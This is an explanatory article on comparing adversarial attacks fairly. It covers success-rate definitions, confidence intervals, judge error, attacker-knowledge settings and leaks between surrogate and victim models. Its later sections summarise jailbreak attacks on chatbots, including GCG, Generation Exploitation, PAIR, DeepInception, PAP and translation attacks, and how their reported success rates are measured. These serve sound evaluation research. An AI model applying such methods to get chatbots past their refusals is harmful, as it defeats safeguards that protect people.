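# How to compare adversarial attacks fairly: data splits, bootstrap confidence intervals and victim models the attacker has not seen

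## Attacks, victims and what a success rate measures

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model fail. The attacker may want an image classifier to misread a stop sign, or a chatbot to answer a request its makers trained it to refuse. Research on such attacks dates back to at least 2004, when computer scientists showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past filters while keeping the message readable (Biggio and Roli, *Wild Patterns*, 2017).

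New attacks appear constantly, usually with higher reported success rates than earlier ones. A higher rate can mean a better attack or an easier test, and telling which requires some vocabulary and a little statistics.

### An image and a graph

The best-known attacks on images change the pixels by amounts too small to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered a series of photographs in this way until the image classifier AlexNet labelled every one an ostrich. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fooled another classifier, GoogLeNet, with a single quick calculation. In their famous example, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), they changed the label from "panda" to "gibbon" by shifting each pixel by about the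 smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

Their explanation was mostly arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of average size m and adds up the results. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε in the harmful direction, the total changes by ε × m × n. An image has many pixels, so the total can change a lot even when ε is too small to see.

Graphs are open to the same kind of interference. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges. In a citation network, the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. A graph neural network can sort the papers by topic, using the words in each abstract and the citations between papers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduces Nettack, an attack that adds or removes a few citations or words so that the classifier assigns one chosen paper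 to the wrong topic. On a network of 2,810 papers, a standard classifier got 90% of the chosen papers right before the attack and 1% afterwards.

### The vocabulary

The two examples differ in timing. Goodfellow and colleagues altered a picture and showed it to a network that had finished training, which is evasion. Poisoning changes the data that a model trains on. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks. The 1% figure for citation networks comes from poisoning. Zügner and colleagues altered the graph and then trained the classifier from scratch on the altered version. This makes sense because such a classifier usually trains on the whole graph, including the papers whose topics it will later have to predict, so altering those papers also alters the training data.

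The victim is the model on which researchers finally test an attack. (Many papers call it the "target model".) Attackers often know little about it, though how little varies from study to study. They may therefore build the attack on a surrogate, a stand-in model of their own, and hope that it also works on the victim. When it does, the attack transfers, in the sense that Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) give the word in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*

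Attacks can transfer between two models better in one direction than in the other. Szegedy and colleagues trained two simple classifiers of handwritten digits that differed only in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. Images built to defeat the heavily regularised classifier produced an error rate of 87.1% on the lightly regularised one. In the opposite direction, the error rate was 11.7%. But the more successful images had also been changed more, by an average of 0.1 against 0.062 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, so some of the gap may reflect the larger change.

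A comparison needs a budget, which is a limit on what an attack may change, query or compute. For images, the budget is often the most that any pixel may change. In their main tests, Zügner and colleagues allowed Nettack as many changes as the targeted paper had citation links, plus two. For a language model, a natural budget is the number of tries.

A target item is one thing that the attack is tried on: an image, a graph node, or a request to a chatbot.

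### The success rate as a formula

The attack success rate is the share of target items on which the attack achieves its stated goal. For an attack A, a victim V and n target items,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(A,V) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

where s_i is 1 if the attack succeeds on item i within its budget and 0 if it fails. Something has to decide between the 1 and the 0. With an image classifier a comparison of labels will do. With a chatbot the decision falls to a judge, which may be a written rule, another model or a person.

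Researchers also disagree about which items belong in n. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) includes every item. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of software that flags manipulated images, includes only the items that the victim classified correctly before the attack, so that the victim's ordinary mistakes do not count as the attacker's successes. Suppose a victim misreads 10 of 100 images both before and after an attack, and the attack flips 36 of the other 90. The success rate is 46% by the first definition and 40% by the second. This difference matters for interpreting the 11.7% in the digit experiment, because that classifier already misread 10% of the training images without an attack.

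When a study repeats the experiment, the success rate is an average over more outcomes. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) used five data splits, three training runs per split and 50 target nodes per run, so a single percentage is an average of 750 outcomes.

### Attack A and attack B

Suppose a team wants to compare two attacks, A and B. It first splits the data into three parts. It trains the victim model on the training data and uses the validation data to choose settings, such as how long to train. The team holds back the test data until the end and takes the target items from them.

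The team draws five such splits and trains a victim on each. In every split it tries both attacks on the same 100 target items. The results vary somewhat between splits, but over all five, A succeeds in 225 of 500 tries (45%) and B in 205 of 500 (41%).

Attack A succeeded more often in these 1,000 tries, but calling it the better attack is a claim about items the team didn't test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the situation to a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years and 40% of those on the old one do, the difference among those patients is a fact. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is superior is making a claim about future patients, and is also assuming that three-year survival is the right outcome to compare and that side effects can be left out.

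Statisticians call the quantity that such a claim is about the estimand, and the number from the experiment is an estimate of it. The 45% could estimate A's success rate on these particular items, on all the papers in this citation network, or on citation networks in general. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the agency's work on evaluation statistics, similarly distinguishes two estimands for tests of language models, accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty about the wider population is larger, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the population. The same could easily be true of A and B.

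### Where four points can come from

Attacks A and B were run on the same items and victims, which rules out some accidental differences. A batch of easy items, for example, raises both success rates and doesn't necessarily create a gap between them. The comparison can mislead when some circumstance favors one attack over the other, and there are at least seven such circumstances to check.

The first source of chance variation is the data split. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) trained models on five tasks and varied one source of chance at a time, with 200 repetitions for each. Results varied most with which examples were drawn for training and testing. All the sources together produced variation about as large as the improvements being published in those fields. The study measured ordinary accuracy, not attack success,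 but an attack's success rate also depends on a trained model, so there is little reason to expect it to vary less.

A victim model also depends on random choices made during training. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines these choices. With a different seed, the same program begins from different weights and reads the data in a different order. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one digit classifier with five seeds and got a test error of 0.77% four times and 0.83% once, a small difference. Bouthillier and colleagues likewise found that starting weights usually contributed less than half as much variance as the draw of the data. Even so, a victim is only one of many models that the same program could have produced.

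The choice of target nodes and the choice of victim model can each favour one attack over another. Well-connected nodes tend to be harder to attack, and Ngo and colleagues point out that the usual way of choosing targets may include too few of them. That would favour an attack that does well only on sparsely connected nodes. In their results on one citation network, with a budget of one change, the PR-BCD attack misled a standard classifier on 32.1% of targets and the SGA attack on 26.3%. Against a classifier with a built-in defence, the figures were 8.1% and 8.4%, so PR-BCD no longer led.

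Differences in tuning are harder for readers to detect. Ngo and colleagues report that researchers frequently test a new attack under more favourable conditions than the older attacks they compare it with. If A's inventors spent a month tuning A but ran B with its default settings, the four-point gap may be due to the extra tuning.

The number of attempts matters because an attack that gets ten tries at each request, and needs only one success, will usually score higher than the same attack with one try. The last factor is the judge, whose mistakes can distort the success rate more than one might expect.

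### Sampling error and bias

Some of these problems shrink as the team collects more data. Sampling error is the difference between an estimate and its estimand that comes from having tested only some of the possible cases. If the tries are independent and the true success rate is p, the typical size of this error, the standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 45%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 items, 2.2 points with 500 and 0.2 points with 50,000.

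A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. For A's 45% on 500 tries, the usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 40.6% to 49.4%. The "95%" means that if the team repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. This interval is probably too narrow, because all the items in a split share one victim and their outcomes are therefore not fully independent. As Bouthillier and colleagues note, correlated errors spread the results more widely than the simple formula predicts.

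Bias is a systematic error that pushes the estimate in the same direction every time, and more data does nothing to remove it. The judge is the clearest case. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the reported rate will then average

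$$\mathrm{TPR}\times\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two chatbots, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. The reported success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each. These rates would result if the judge recognised 76% of successes and counted 16% of failures as successes on the first chatbot, with 90% and 30% on the second.

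The same thing can happen when comparing two attacks on one chatbot. Some attacks append gibberish to a request, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that this may provoke confused answers that a judge misclassifies as compliance. Suppose that attacks A and B both truly succeed on 40% of items, and that the judge correctly labels 90% of each attack's successes. If it also labels 15% of A's failures and a little over 8% of B's as successes, the measured success rates will be 45% for A and 41% for B, a four-point gap due entirely to the judge's errors.

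With 50,000 items per attack, the team would get much narrower intervals, still centred on 45% and 41%. More items also wouldn't correct for unequal tuning or unequal numbers of attempts. Random variation from the split, the seed and the items averages out if the team draws new ones of each. Running more items against the same five victims doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of victims.

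## Stating what the attacker knows about the victim

The team comparing attacks A and B trained the victims itself, so it has their data, code and weights. A real attacker usually has much less. If the team lets attack A use more of this information than attack B, the four-point gap may reflect only that difference. So before running anything, the team needs to write down what it assumes the attacker knows.

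### A list with four entries

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as a list:

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, \mathbf{w})$$

Here D is the victim's training data, and X is the set of features the model takes as input, such as pixels or the words of an abstract. The learning algorithm, including the objective that training minimises, is f, and the trained parameters are w. A hat over an entry means that the attacker uses a substitute because they lack the original. For instance, D̂ is a dataset that the attacker collected from a similar source, and ŵ is the set of parameters of a surrogate model trained on D̂.

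Four common settings differ only in where the hats go:

| Setting | Knowledge | Attacker's position |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | (D, X, f, w) | Has the trained victim and its data |
| Gray-box, surrogate data | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | Knows the type of model and trains one on other data |
| Gray-box, surrogate learner | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | Also guesses the type of model |
| Black-box | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Also guesses the features |

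Even a black-box attacker knows something about the victim. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that uses features of a program's behavior when it runs. Adding code that never executes can't affect such a detector, so the attacker must at least know what kind of features it uses. The attacker also knows the detector's purpose, and therefore roughly what kind of data it was trained on.

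The names of the settings are less reliable than the lists of what the attacker knows. Demontis and colleagues, a group that includes Biggio and Roli, use the same four entries under the letter κ, but their "black-box" attacker has (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), which is gray-box in the table above. Their attacker also can't send inputs to the victim and see the outputs, while Biggio and Roli's black-box attacker can. Two papers that both report a black-box success rate of 40% may therefore have tested attackers with different knowledge and access.

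Research on transfer very often assumes another combination, (D, X, f̂, ŵ), in which the attacker has every record the victim trained on but doesn't know what model it uses. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, object that the opposite is more realistic, since companies often publish the type of model they use but rarely share their labelled data.

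### Preprocessing, defences and queries

The four entries leave out three things that can change a result. One is preprocessing, the changes made to an input before it reaches the model. Classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, often shrink each picture to 224 by 224 pixels. If the attacker works at a different size, the shrinking may blur away the small changes the attack depends on. Readers can't tell from the statement that the attacker "knows the features" whether this includes the resizing.

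An attacker may also know the victim's defence and its exact settings, only the type of defence, or only a list of defences that the victim might have. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in a survey of attacks on image classifiers, treat this information as a separate category, alongside information about the model, data and training. None of the attacks in the 83 recent papers they gathered used any information about defences.

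An attacker who learns only whether the victim has a defence can choose a better surrogate. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, building each attack on both defended and undefended surrogates. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, undefended surrogates lowered the accuracy of undefended victims by 49.2 percentage points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended victims, even the worst defended surrogate lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more than the undefended ones did. On ImageNet, the gaps were about 25 and 1.7 points.

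The last omission is whether and how the attacker can query the victim. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks that don't require the victim's weights, separates attackers who can query the victim from those who can't. It sorts the victim's answers into three kinds: the predicted label alone, scores for the few most likely labels, or scores for all labels. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks with all the scores almost always succeeded. A knowledge statement therefore needs both the number of queries and the kind of answer.

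For A and B, the full statement might read as follows. Both attacks may use the whole citation graph and the text of every abstract, but not the topic labels that the victim trained on. The attacker may assume that the victim is a graph neural network, but doesn't know which kind. The attacker knows how the victim turns an abstract into numbers, but not its weights or whether it has a defence, and can't query it.

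Fenaux and Kerschbaum rank one attacker above another when the first can compute everything the second receives. For example, an attacker with the victim's weights can compute its scores, and an attacker with the scores can read off the label. But an attacker who knows only the architecture can't compute the victim's answers, and one who has only a limited number of answers can't work out the architecture. If one attack needs the architecture and the other needs the answers, the team can't call either attack less demanding.

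If one attack has access to surrogate models and another doesn't, a fair comparison gives both the same surrogates. Suya and colleagues did this for ODS-RGF, which uses four surrogates to guide its queries. In the original comparison, ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average, and the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates, needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first tried images that fooled the surrogates, and ran the Square Attack only on those that did not also fool the victim. This version needed 117 queries on average and succeeded on every image, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF.

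### The eight cases of DUMB

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) tests attacks while varying what the attacker knows about the victim's dataset sources, model architecture and balance, the three terms behind the name DUMB. Balance means the share of the training data that belongs to each class. The surrogate and victim either match or differ on each of the three, which makes eight cases.

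| Case | Data source | Architecture | Class balance | Victims per surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same | same | same | 1 |
| C2 | same | same | different | 3 |
| C3 | same | different | same | 2 |
| C4 | same | different | different | 6 |
| C5 | different | same | same | 1 |
| C6 | different | same | different | 3 |
| C7 | different | different | same | 2 |
| C8 | different | different | different | 6 |

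The experiment had three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, Alecci and colleagues collected 10,000 images each through Bing and Google. They trained three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11) on each source at four levels of balance, from 50/50 to 20/80. That gave 24 models per task, and each model served as a surrogate against all 24, including itself. This design determines the last column of the table. In C1, the white-box case, the only victim is the surrogate itself.

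Seven attacks that compute their changes from a surrogate produced 12,096 tests. Another 864 tests used six simple alterations that need no surrogate, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square.

Architecture mattered most. The surrogate-based attacks worked much better when the surrogate and victim had the same architecture (C1, C2, C5 and C6) and nearly failed in the other four cases. The ranking of the attacks also changed. On the men-and-women task, the simple alterations beat the surrogate-based attacks in 101 of 336 pairings, most often where the architectures differed. A black square takes almost no computation, so an elaborate attack that loses to one in C8 has a problem that would not be visible in its white-box results.

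When the victim had trained on a 20/80 class mix, images from the rare class were easy to attack and images from the common class were very hard. An attack's success rate against such a victim therefore depends on how many target images come from each class.

The evidence on data source is weaker. Alecci and colleagues analysed this factor separately, comparing attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained victims with attacks in the opposite direction. On the men-and-women task, the Google-trained victims were easier to attack. But the surrogate and victim had different sources in both directions, so the comparison can't measure how much less effective an attack is when the sources differ than when they match.

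The unequal numbers of pairs in the last column make averages over all the cases hard to interpret. C4 and C8 each contain 25% of the pairs, while C1 contains one in 24. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) repeats the experiment on victims with adversarial training, a defence in which developers add attacked images to the training data. The surrogates had no such training. In 20.5% of the comparisons, the defence made the victim easier to attack. The paper reports the highest rates of failure for C4 and C8, at 32.0% and 28.7%, but these figures are shares of all failures, so they are high partly because these two cases contain so many of the pairs.

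The cases contain different numbers of pairs, so their failures are easier to compare per pair. The four cases with different architectures have 67% of the pairs and 81% of the failures, so the defence backfired about twice as often per pair there as in the other four. The four cases with different data sources have half of the pairs and 48% of the failures, which suggests that the source made little difference. Many of the failures were small in absolute terms. About 73% involved attacks that had succeeded less than a fifth of the time before the defence, and a rise from 2% to 3% counts as a failure just as a rise from 40% to 60% does.

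### The deepfake version

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the scheme to software that recognises faked faces. They kept the class balance the same throughout, which leaves C1, C3, C5 and C7. Five detectors served as both surrogates and victims, and three attacks altered the images: FGSM, which takes one step, PGD, which takes several, and FPBA, which also changes the frequency patterns that some detectors rely on. Before any defence, the success rates were:

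| Case | FGSM | PGD | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 71.7% | 99.6% | 85.8% |
| C3 | 56.5% | 89.8% | 59.9% |
| C5 | 48.4% | 65.1% | 45.5% |
| C7 | 49.2% | 66.7% | 51.5% |

The drop from C1 to C3 is a fair measure of how much the attacker loses by using a different architecture from the victim's. PGD lost about 10 points and FPBA about 26.

C5 and C7 are harder to interpret. In the original scheme, they represent an attacker whose surrogate was trained on different data from the victim. Serrano and colleagues instead trained all surrogates and victims on the same dataset, FaceForensics++, and took only the attacked images from a second dataset, Celeb-DF-V2. In their C5, the attacker has the victim model itself, including its weights, so PGD's fall from 99.6% to 65.1% can't be due to the attacker knowing less about the victim.

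However, the detectors worked less well on the new dataset. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing, their average score without any attack was 95.4 on the familiar dataset and 79.8 on the new one. All three attacks also did slightly better in C7 than in C5, although the C7 attacker has the wrong architecture. Serrano and colleagues conclude that attackers don't need the defender's data to do serious damage. That may be true, but the attackers in this experiment still had that data.

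### How much of the data the attacker shares

Attackers vary in how closely their data match the victim's, and Suya and colleagues reduce this range to three levels. With no overlap, the attacker's data share neither inputs nor labels with the victim's. With partial overlap, they share some inputs or labels, for example because the victim trained partly on public data. With complete overlap, the attacker has the same data or a fresh sample from the same source.

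The third level covers attackers who have the victim's actual records and attackers who have only similar ones. Experiments on unseen victims usually aim to imitate the second kind, so a knowledge statement that reports "complete overlap" should also give the percentage of records in common. Downloaded models count too, because an attacker who uses a public model trained on data like the victim's benefits from that data without having it.

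Suya and colleagues write that removing a high overlap between the surrogate's and victim's training data can greatly weaken an attack, but the study they cite, by Richards and colleagues, has more mixed results. Richards and colleagues trained each surrogate and each victim on half of the available data. The two models got different halves at zero overlap and the same half at full overlap, so the amount of training data stayed constant. They also varied how many classes the two models had in common, and ran each combination five times.

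On two datasets with 100 classes, CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, attacks worked better the more data the models shared, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The correlation was only 0.32 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.43, so attacks tended to do better with less shared data. Richards and colleagues had no explanation for this reversal.

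Shared records seem to help the attacker on the larger tasks, but nobody could use these results to correct a published success rate for overlap. It is safer to remove the overlap, or to measure and report it. Richards and colleagues also found that on the two larger datasets, results varied more from run to run when the surrogate and victim had fewer classes in common, so studies of poorly informed attackers will probably need more repetitions.

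### Four leaks and how to find them

A team can state strict limits on what the attacker knows and still break them by accident, because the same people usually run both the attack and the victim model. Information about the victim is especially likely to leak into the attack in four ways.

The surrogate and the victim may have trained on the same records. Comparing record numbers catches the obvious cases, and a search for near-identical files catches copies under other names. The search has to cover both training sets together. Alecci and colleagues removed an average of 254 duplicates from within each of their datasets, but the same photograph can turn up on both Bing and Google. Serrano and colleagues divided their material by video so that frames of one clip couldn't land in both the training and the test data, and the same rule makes sense when dividing data between surrogate and victim.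 If both models are fine-tuned versions of a public model, they also share its training data.

Another leak comes from tuning the attack on the victim. Most attacks have settings such as the size of each step, and a researcher who tries ten values on the victim and keeps the best has used information the attacker wouldn't have. Alecci and colleagues avoided this by tuning on the attacker's own model, the surrogate. For each attack, they chose the strength with the highest success rate there that still kept the altered images similar enough to the originals. Readers can check a published attack by rerunning its tuning on the surrogate alone and seeing whether it selects the same settings. If the published settings differ from victim to victim, the attack may have been tuned on the victims.

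The decision about when to stop an attack can also rely on information the attacker wouldn't have. Many attacks improve an image step by step, and a researcher can stop as soon as the victim gives the wrong answer. An attacker without query access can't see when that happens, and Suya and colleagues show that the surrogate is a poor guide to it. Their attacks reached 100% success on the surrogates almost at once, while success on the victims was still low and rising. Against one defended victim, success peaked after about ten steps, but the attack's own measure of progress kept improving long afterwards. A researcher who reports the peak is reporting a result the attacker could have reached only by luck. To check for this, a reader can look for a number of steps fixed in advance and recompute the success rate at that number.

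The hardest leak to spot is trying several surrogates and reporting the one that worked best on the victim. Suppose five surrogates each have a true success rate of 40%, and the team tests each on 100 items. If their results vary independently, the highest measured rate will average about 46%. That gain is larger than the gap between A and B. An attacker would have to choose a surrogate in advance and has no dependable rule for doing so, since Alecci and colleagues found no architecture that was consistently the best.

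Readers can look for this leak by checking how many surrogates the researchers trained and whether they report all the results. Fenaux and colleagues handled the problem well. Before testing any transfer, they ranked their surrogates by resistance to a white-box attack and picked the worst, median and best. They also used none of the 18 surrogates as victims.

For attacks that make no queries, the team can prevent the last three leaks by building the attacks on a computer that has no access to the victims, saving the finished images or graphs, and only then running the victims on them. For query attacks, the team can log every call to the victim, including those made during tuning, and count them all against the limit.

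### When the split is the secret

In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn what was in the victim's training data, which most attacks use only to reach some other goal. The attacker has a record, such as a patient's file, and guesses whether the victim model was trained on it. If the model was trained only on people with a certain disease, correctly guessing that a patient's file was included reveals that patient's diagnosis. Biggio and Roli call this kind of attack a privacy violation.

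If an attack tries to infer whether a record was in the training data, the attacker must have only partial knowledge of that data, written D̂ instead of D, because an attacker who had all of it could look up the answer. The attacker may know the pool of records from which the team drew the training data, but not which ones the team drew. Data splits are often published so that everyone can use the same ones, but here that would reveal which records were drawn. The team can instead publish the pool and the procedure for drawing the splits at the start, and the splits themselves only after the attacks are final.

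The check for shared records also has to allow for some overlap, because an attacker in this setting typically trains surrogates on random draws from the same pool as the victim's records. If surrogate and victim each use a random half of the pool, about 50% of the victim's records should also be in the surrogate's half. An overlap of 70% would suggest that information about the split has leaked.

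The attacker can also score well without learning anything from the victim. If 70% of the records in the pool were used for training, guessing that every record is a member is right 70% of the time. Testing equal numbers of members and non-members lowers the accuracy of that guess to 50%. Both groups should come from the same source and period, or an attack may succeed just by telling old records from new ones.

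### Does a restricted attacker prove anything?

Some researchers would object to withholding information from the attacker. A defence can look strong simply because nobody designed an attack against it. On this view, only a fully informed attacker shows how weak the victim really is, and Biggio and Roli recommend the white-box setting for worst-case tests for this reason. The withheld information can also leak, and a low success rate against a victim with an unknown architecture gives little assurance once the architecture is public.

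The evidence partly supports this objection. According to Fenaux and colleagues, earlier benchmarks built their attacks only on undefended surrogates, which can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. Those victims would have looked much weaker if the attacker had known a little more about them.

But giving the attacker full knowledge of the victim shows the worst case only if the attack uses that knowledge well. In the deepfake experiment, FGSM succeeded 71.7% of the time with complete access to the victim, while PGD succeeded 89.8% of the time with access only to a different detector. Testing only white-box FGSM would have badly understated the danger.

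The main reply is that the two settings serve different purposes. A developer deciding whether to trust a defence needs to know how badly it can fail, and should assume a well-informed attacker. Someone asking which attack an outsider could use should assume an attacker with limited knowledge and access. Richards and colleagues describe a hospital system that judges patients' pain from their faces. People seeking drugs might want to fool it, but they couldn't query it and wouldn't know its exact categories. A white-box success rate is a poor guide to their chances. Raff, Benaroch and Farris go further and argue that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for models that resist adversarial attacks. Even if they are right, that is a reason to spend less on defences and doesn't show which attack is better.

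White-box tests can also make attacks hard to compare. Against undefended victims, several attacks may succeed nearly every time, as PGD did at 99.6%, which leaves little room for their success rates to differ. Suya and colleagues recommend harder tests, including defended victims and smaller budgets.

The team comparing A and B wants to know which attack works better on victims that the attacker hasn't seen, so its main test should use the restricted attacker. A white-box run on the same victims would also show whether an attack fails for lack of information or would fail even with full access to the victim. If A does better in one test and B in the other, the team should report the results separately, because their average wouldn't describe any actual attacker.

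## Fixing the test of success and the number of attempts

After settling what the attacker knows, the team comparing A and B has to decide what counts as a success and how many tries each attack gets. Both decisions are part of the estimand. Papers use "attack success rate" for two different quantities: the share of requests that a chatbot answers on the first try and the share that it answers at least once in a hundred tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing these rates to comparing patients' two-year survival on one treatment with their three-year survival on another.

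### One response against 392

Their main example is a paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings a chatbot uses to produce text. The paper reported a success rate of 89% against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an older attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request. But Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG optimised its string over 500 steps and then got a single response.

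A short calculation shows how much the extra tries can matter. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

For an attack that works once in a hundred tries, p = 0.01, this gives:

| Tries (K) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
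| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 392 | 98.1% |

An attack that fails on 99% of its tries could still easily beat GCG's 31% if it had 392 tries. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a fairer test would take 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces during its run and count a success if any of them works. Until someone runs that test, the 89% and the 31% don't show which attack is better.

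The formula applies to one request at a time, and it can't convert a one-try success rate for a whole set of requests into a K-try rate. If every request has a 1% chance of success per try, the attack will succeed on about 98% of requests within 392 tries. If half the requests have a 2% chance and the other half have none, the one-try rate is still 1%, but the attack will succeed on only about 50% within 392 tries. Tries also aren't independent when an attack learns from its earlier failures.

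This explains an odd result from Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 13B Chat. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% under most text-generation settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others, and a small chance on each try can add up to a much larger chance of at least one success in 49.

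An attack that gets many tries therefore needs a baseline that gets as many. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack, 50 times each, with highly random sampling. A judge counted at least one response as harmful for 83% of the requests. The requests came from an earlier survey of 17 attacks, which allowed each attack about 50 tries. The best attack in the survey scored 88% against this chatbot, and many of the others scored below 60%. The survey's own baseline, which sent each request only once, scored 31%. The 83% and 88% come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Still, most of the best attack's apparent advantage over the survey's baseline could have come from repetition. Simple baselines for images and graphs also need as many tries as the attacks they are compared with.

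### What counts as a success

Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful attack on a chatbot. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the tests used in seven well-known attack papers. One test checks only that the response contains no stock refusal phrase. Others check whether the response answers the request, is harmful, or breaks a particular company's usage policy.

Even careful human labellers can follow different rules. Huang and colleagues count a response as a success only if it answers the original question completely and clearly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, also counts partial answers and malicious code that wouldn't run, because its labellers assessed whether the model complied. The two studies would therefore score a half-finished, useless answer differently. Either rule is defensible, but a team has to apply the same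 one to both attacks.

The requests need checking too, because a high success rate on requests that are mostly borderline or harmless is weak evidence about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten requests that the survey of 17 attacks had filed under forbidden political activities. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy the survey cited, seven were borderline, and two were harmless.

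In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters when testing jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse. They ran eight attacks on three small chatbots, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 requests each time. Three judges then assessed the responses. The first looked for refusal phrases and counted a success if it found none. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which scored whether the response refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was. The table gives the results for four of the attacks, averaged over the three chatbots.

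| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (another model revises the request) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (a fictional frame) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack ranked first of eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's responses and found that in 31 of 50 cases, the chatbot had only translated the request back into English. The first judge counted these responses as successes because they contained no refusal, although they gave the attacker nothing. But the third judge wasn't always the strictest. It counted 56 successes for DeepInception in 150 cases where the classifier found none.

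The study covers only 50 requests and three small models. Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment once, claim no statistical significance, and did not systematically check Qwen3-30B's verdicts against human labels. Chance can hardly explain DeepInception's fall from 144 successes to 4, but the study doesn't show which judge was right. It also doesn't establish which attack is best, because PAP leads under Qwen3-30B, the same model that wrote PAP's reworded requests. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that the judge in the final test play no part in the attack.

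### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A team that has settled on a definition of success can measure how often its judge gets it wrong. The team can then run the first section's formula for judge error backwards. If R is the reported success rate, TPR the share of successes recognised and FPR the share of failures miscounted, the true rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{R-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

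The judge's errors caused the false four-point gap between A and B in the first section. It recognised 90% of each attack's successes, but also counted 15% of A's failures and about 8.3% of B's as successes. Correcting for these errors gives a success rate of (45 − 15)/(90 − 15), or 40%, for A and (41 − 8.3)/(90 − 8.3), also 40%, for B.

The correction works only if the team measures both error rates separately for each attack and each victim, by having people label a random sample of responses. The sample must include responses the judge marked as failures, or the team can't tell how many successes the judge missed. It must also be fairly large. If the team estimates A's 15% from 100 hand-labelled failures, the standard error is about 3.6 points, which alone adds nearly 3 points of uncertainty to A's corrected rate. Confirming a four-point gap between A and B would require many more labels.

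Some judges may be too inaccurate to correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges on responses from four chatbots under five kinds of attack, one of which simply repeated the plain request. People labelled 6,642 of the responses that one automated judge had marked as harmful, and agreed with it on about 22% of them. Four other judges were tested on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. If a judge is guessing, its TPR and FPR are equal, so the correction formula divides by zero.

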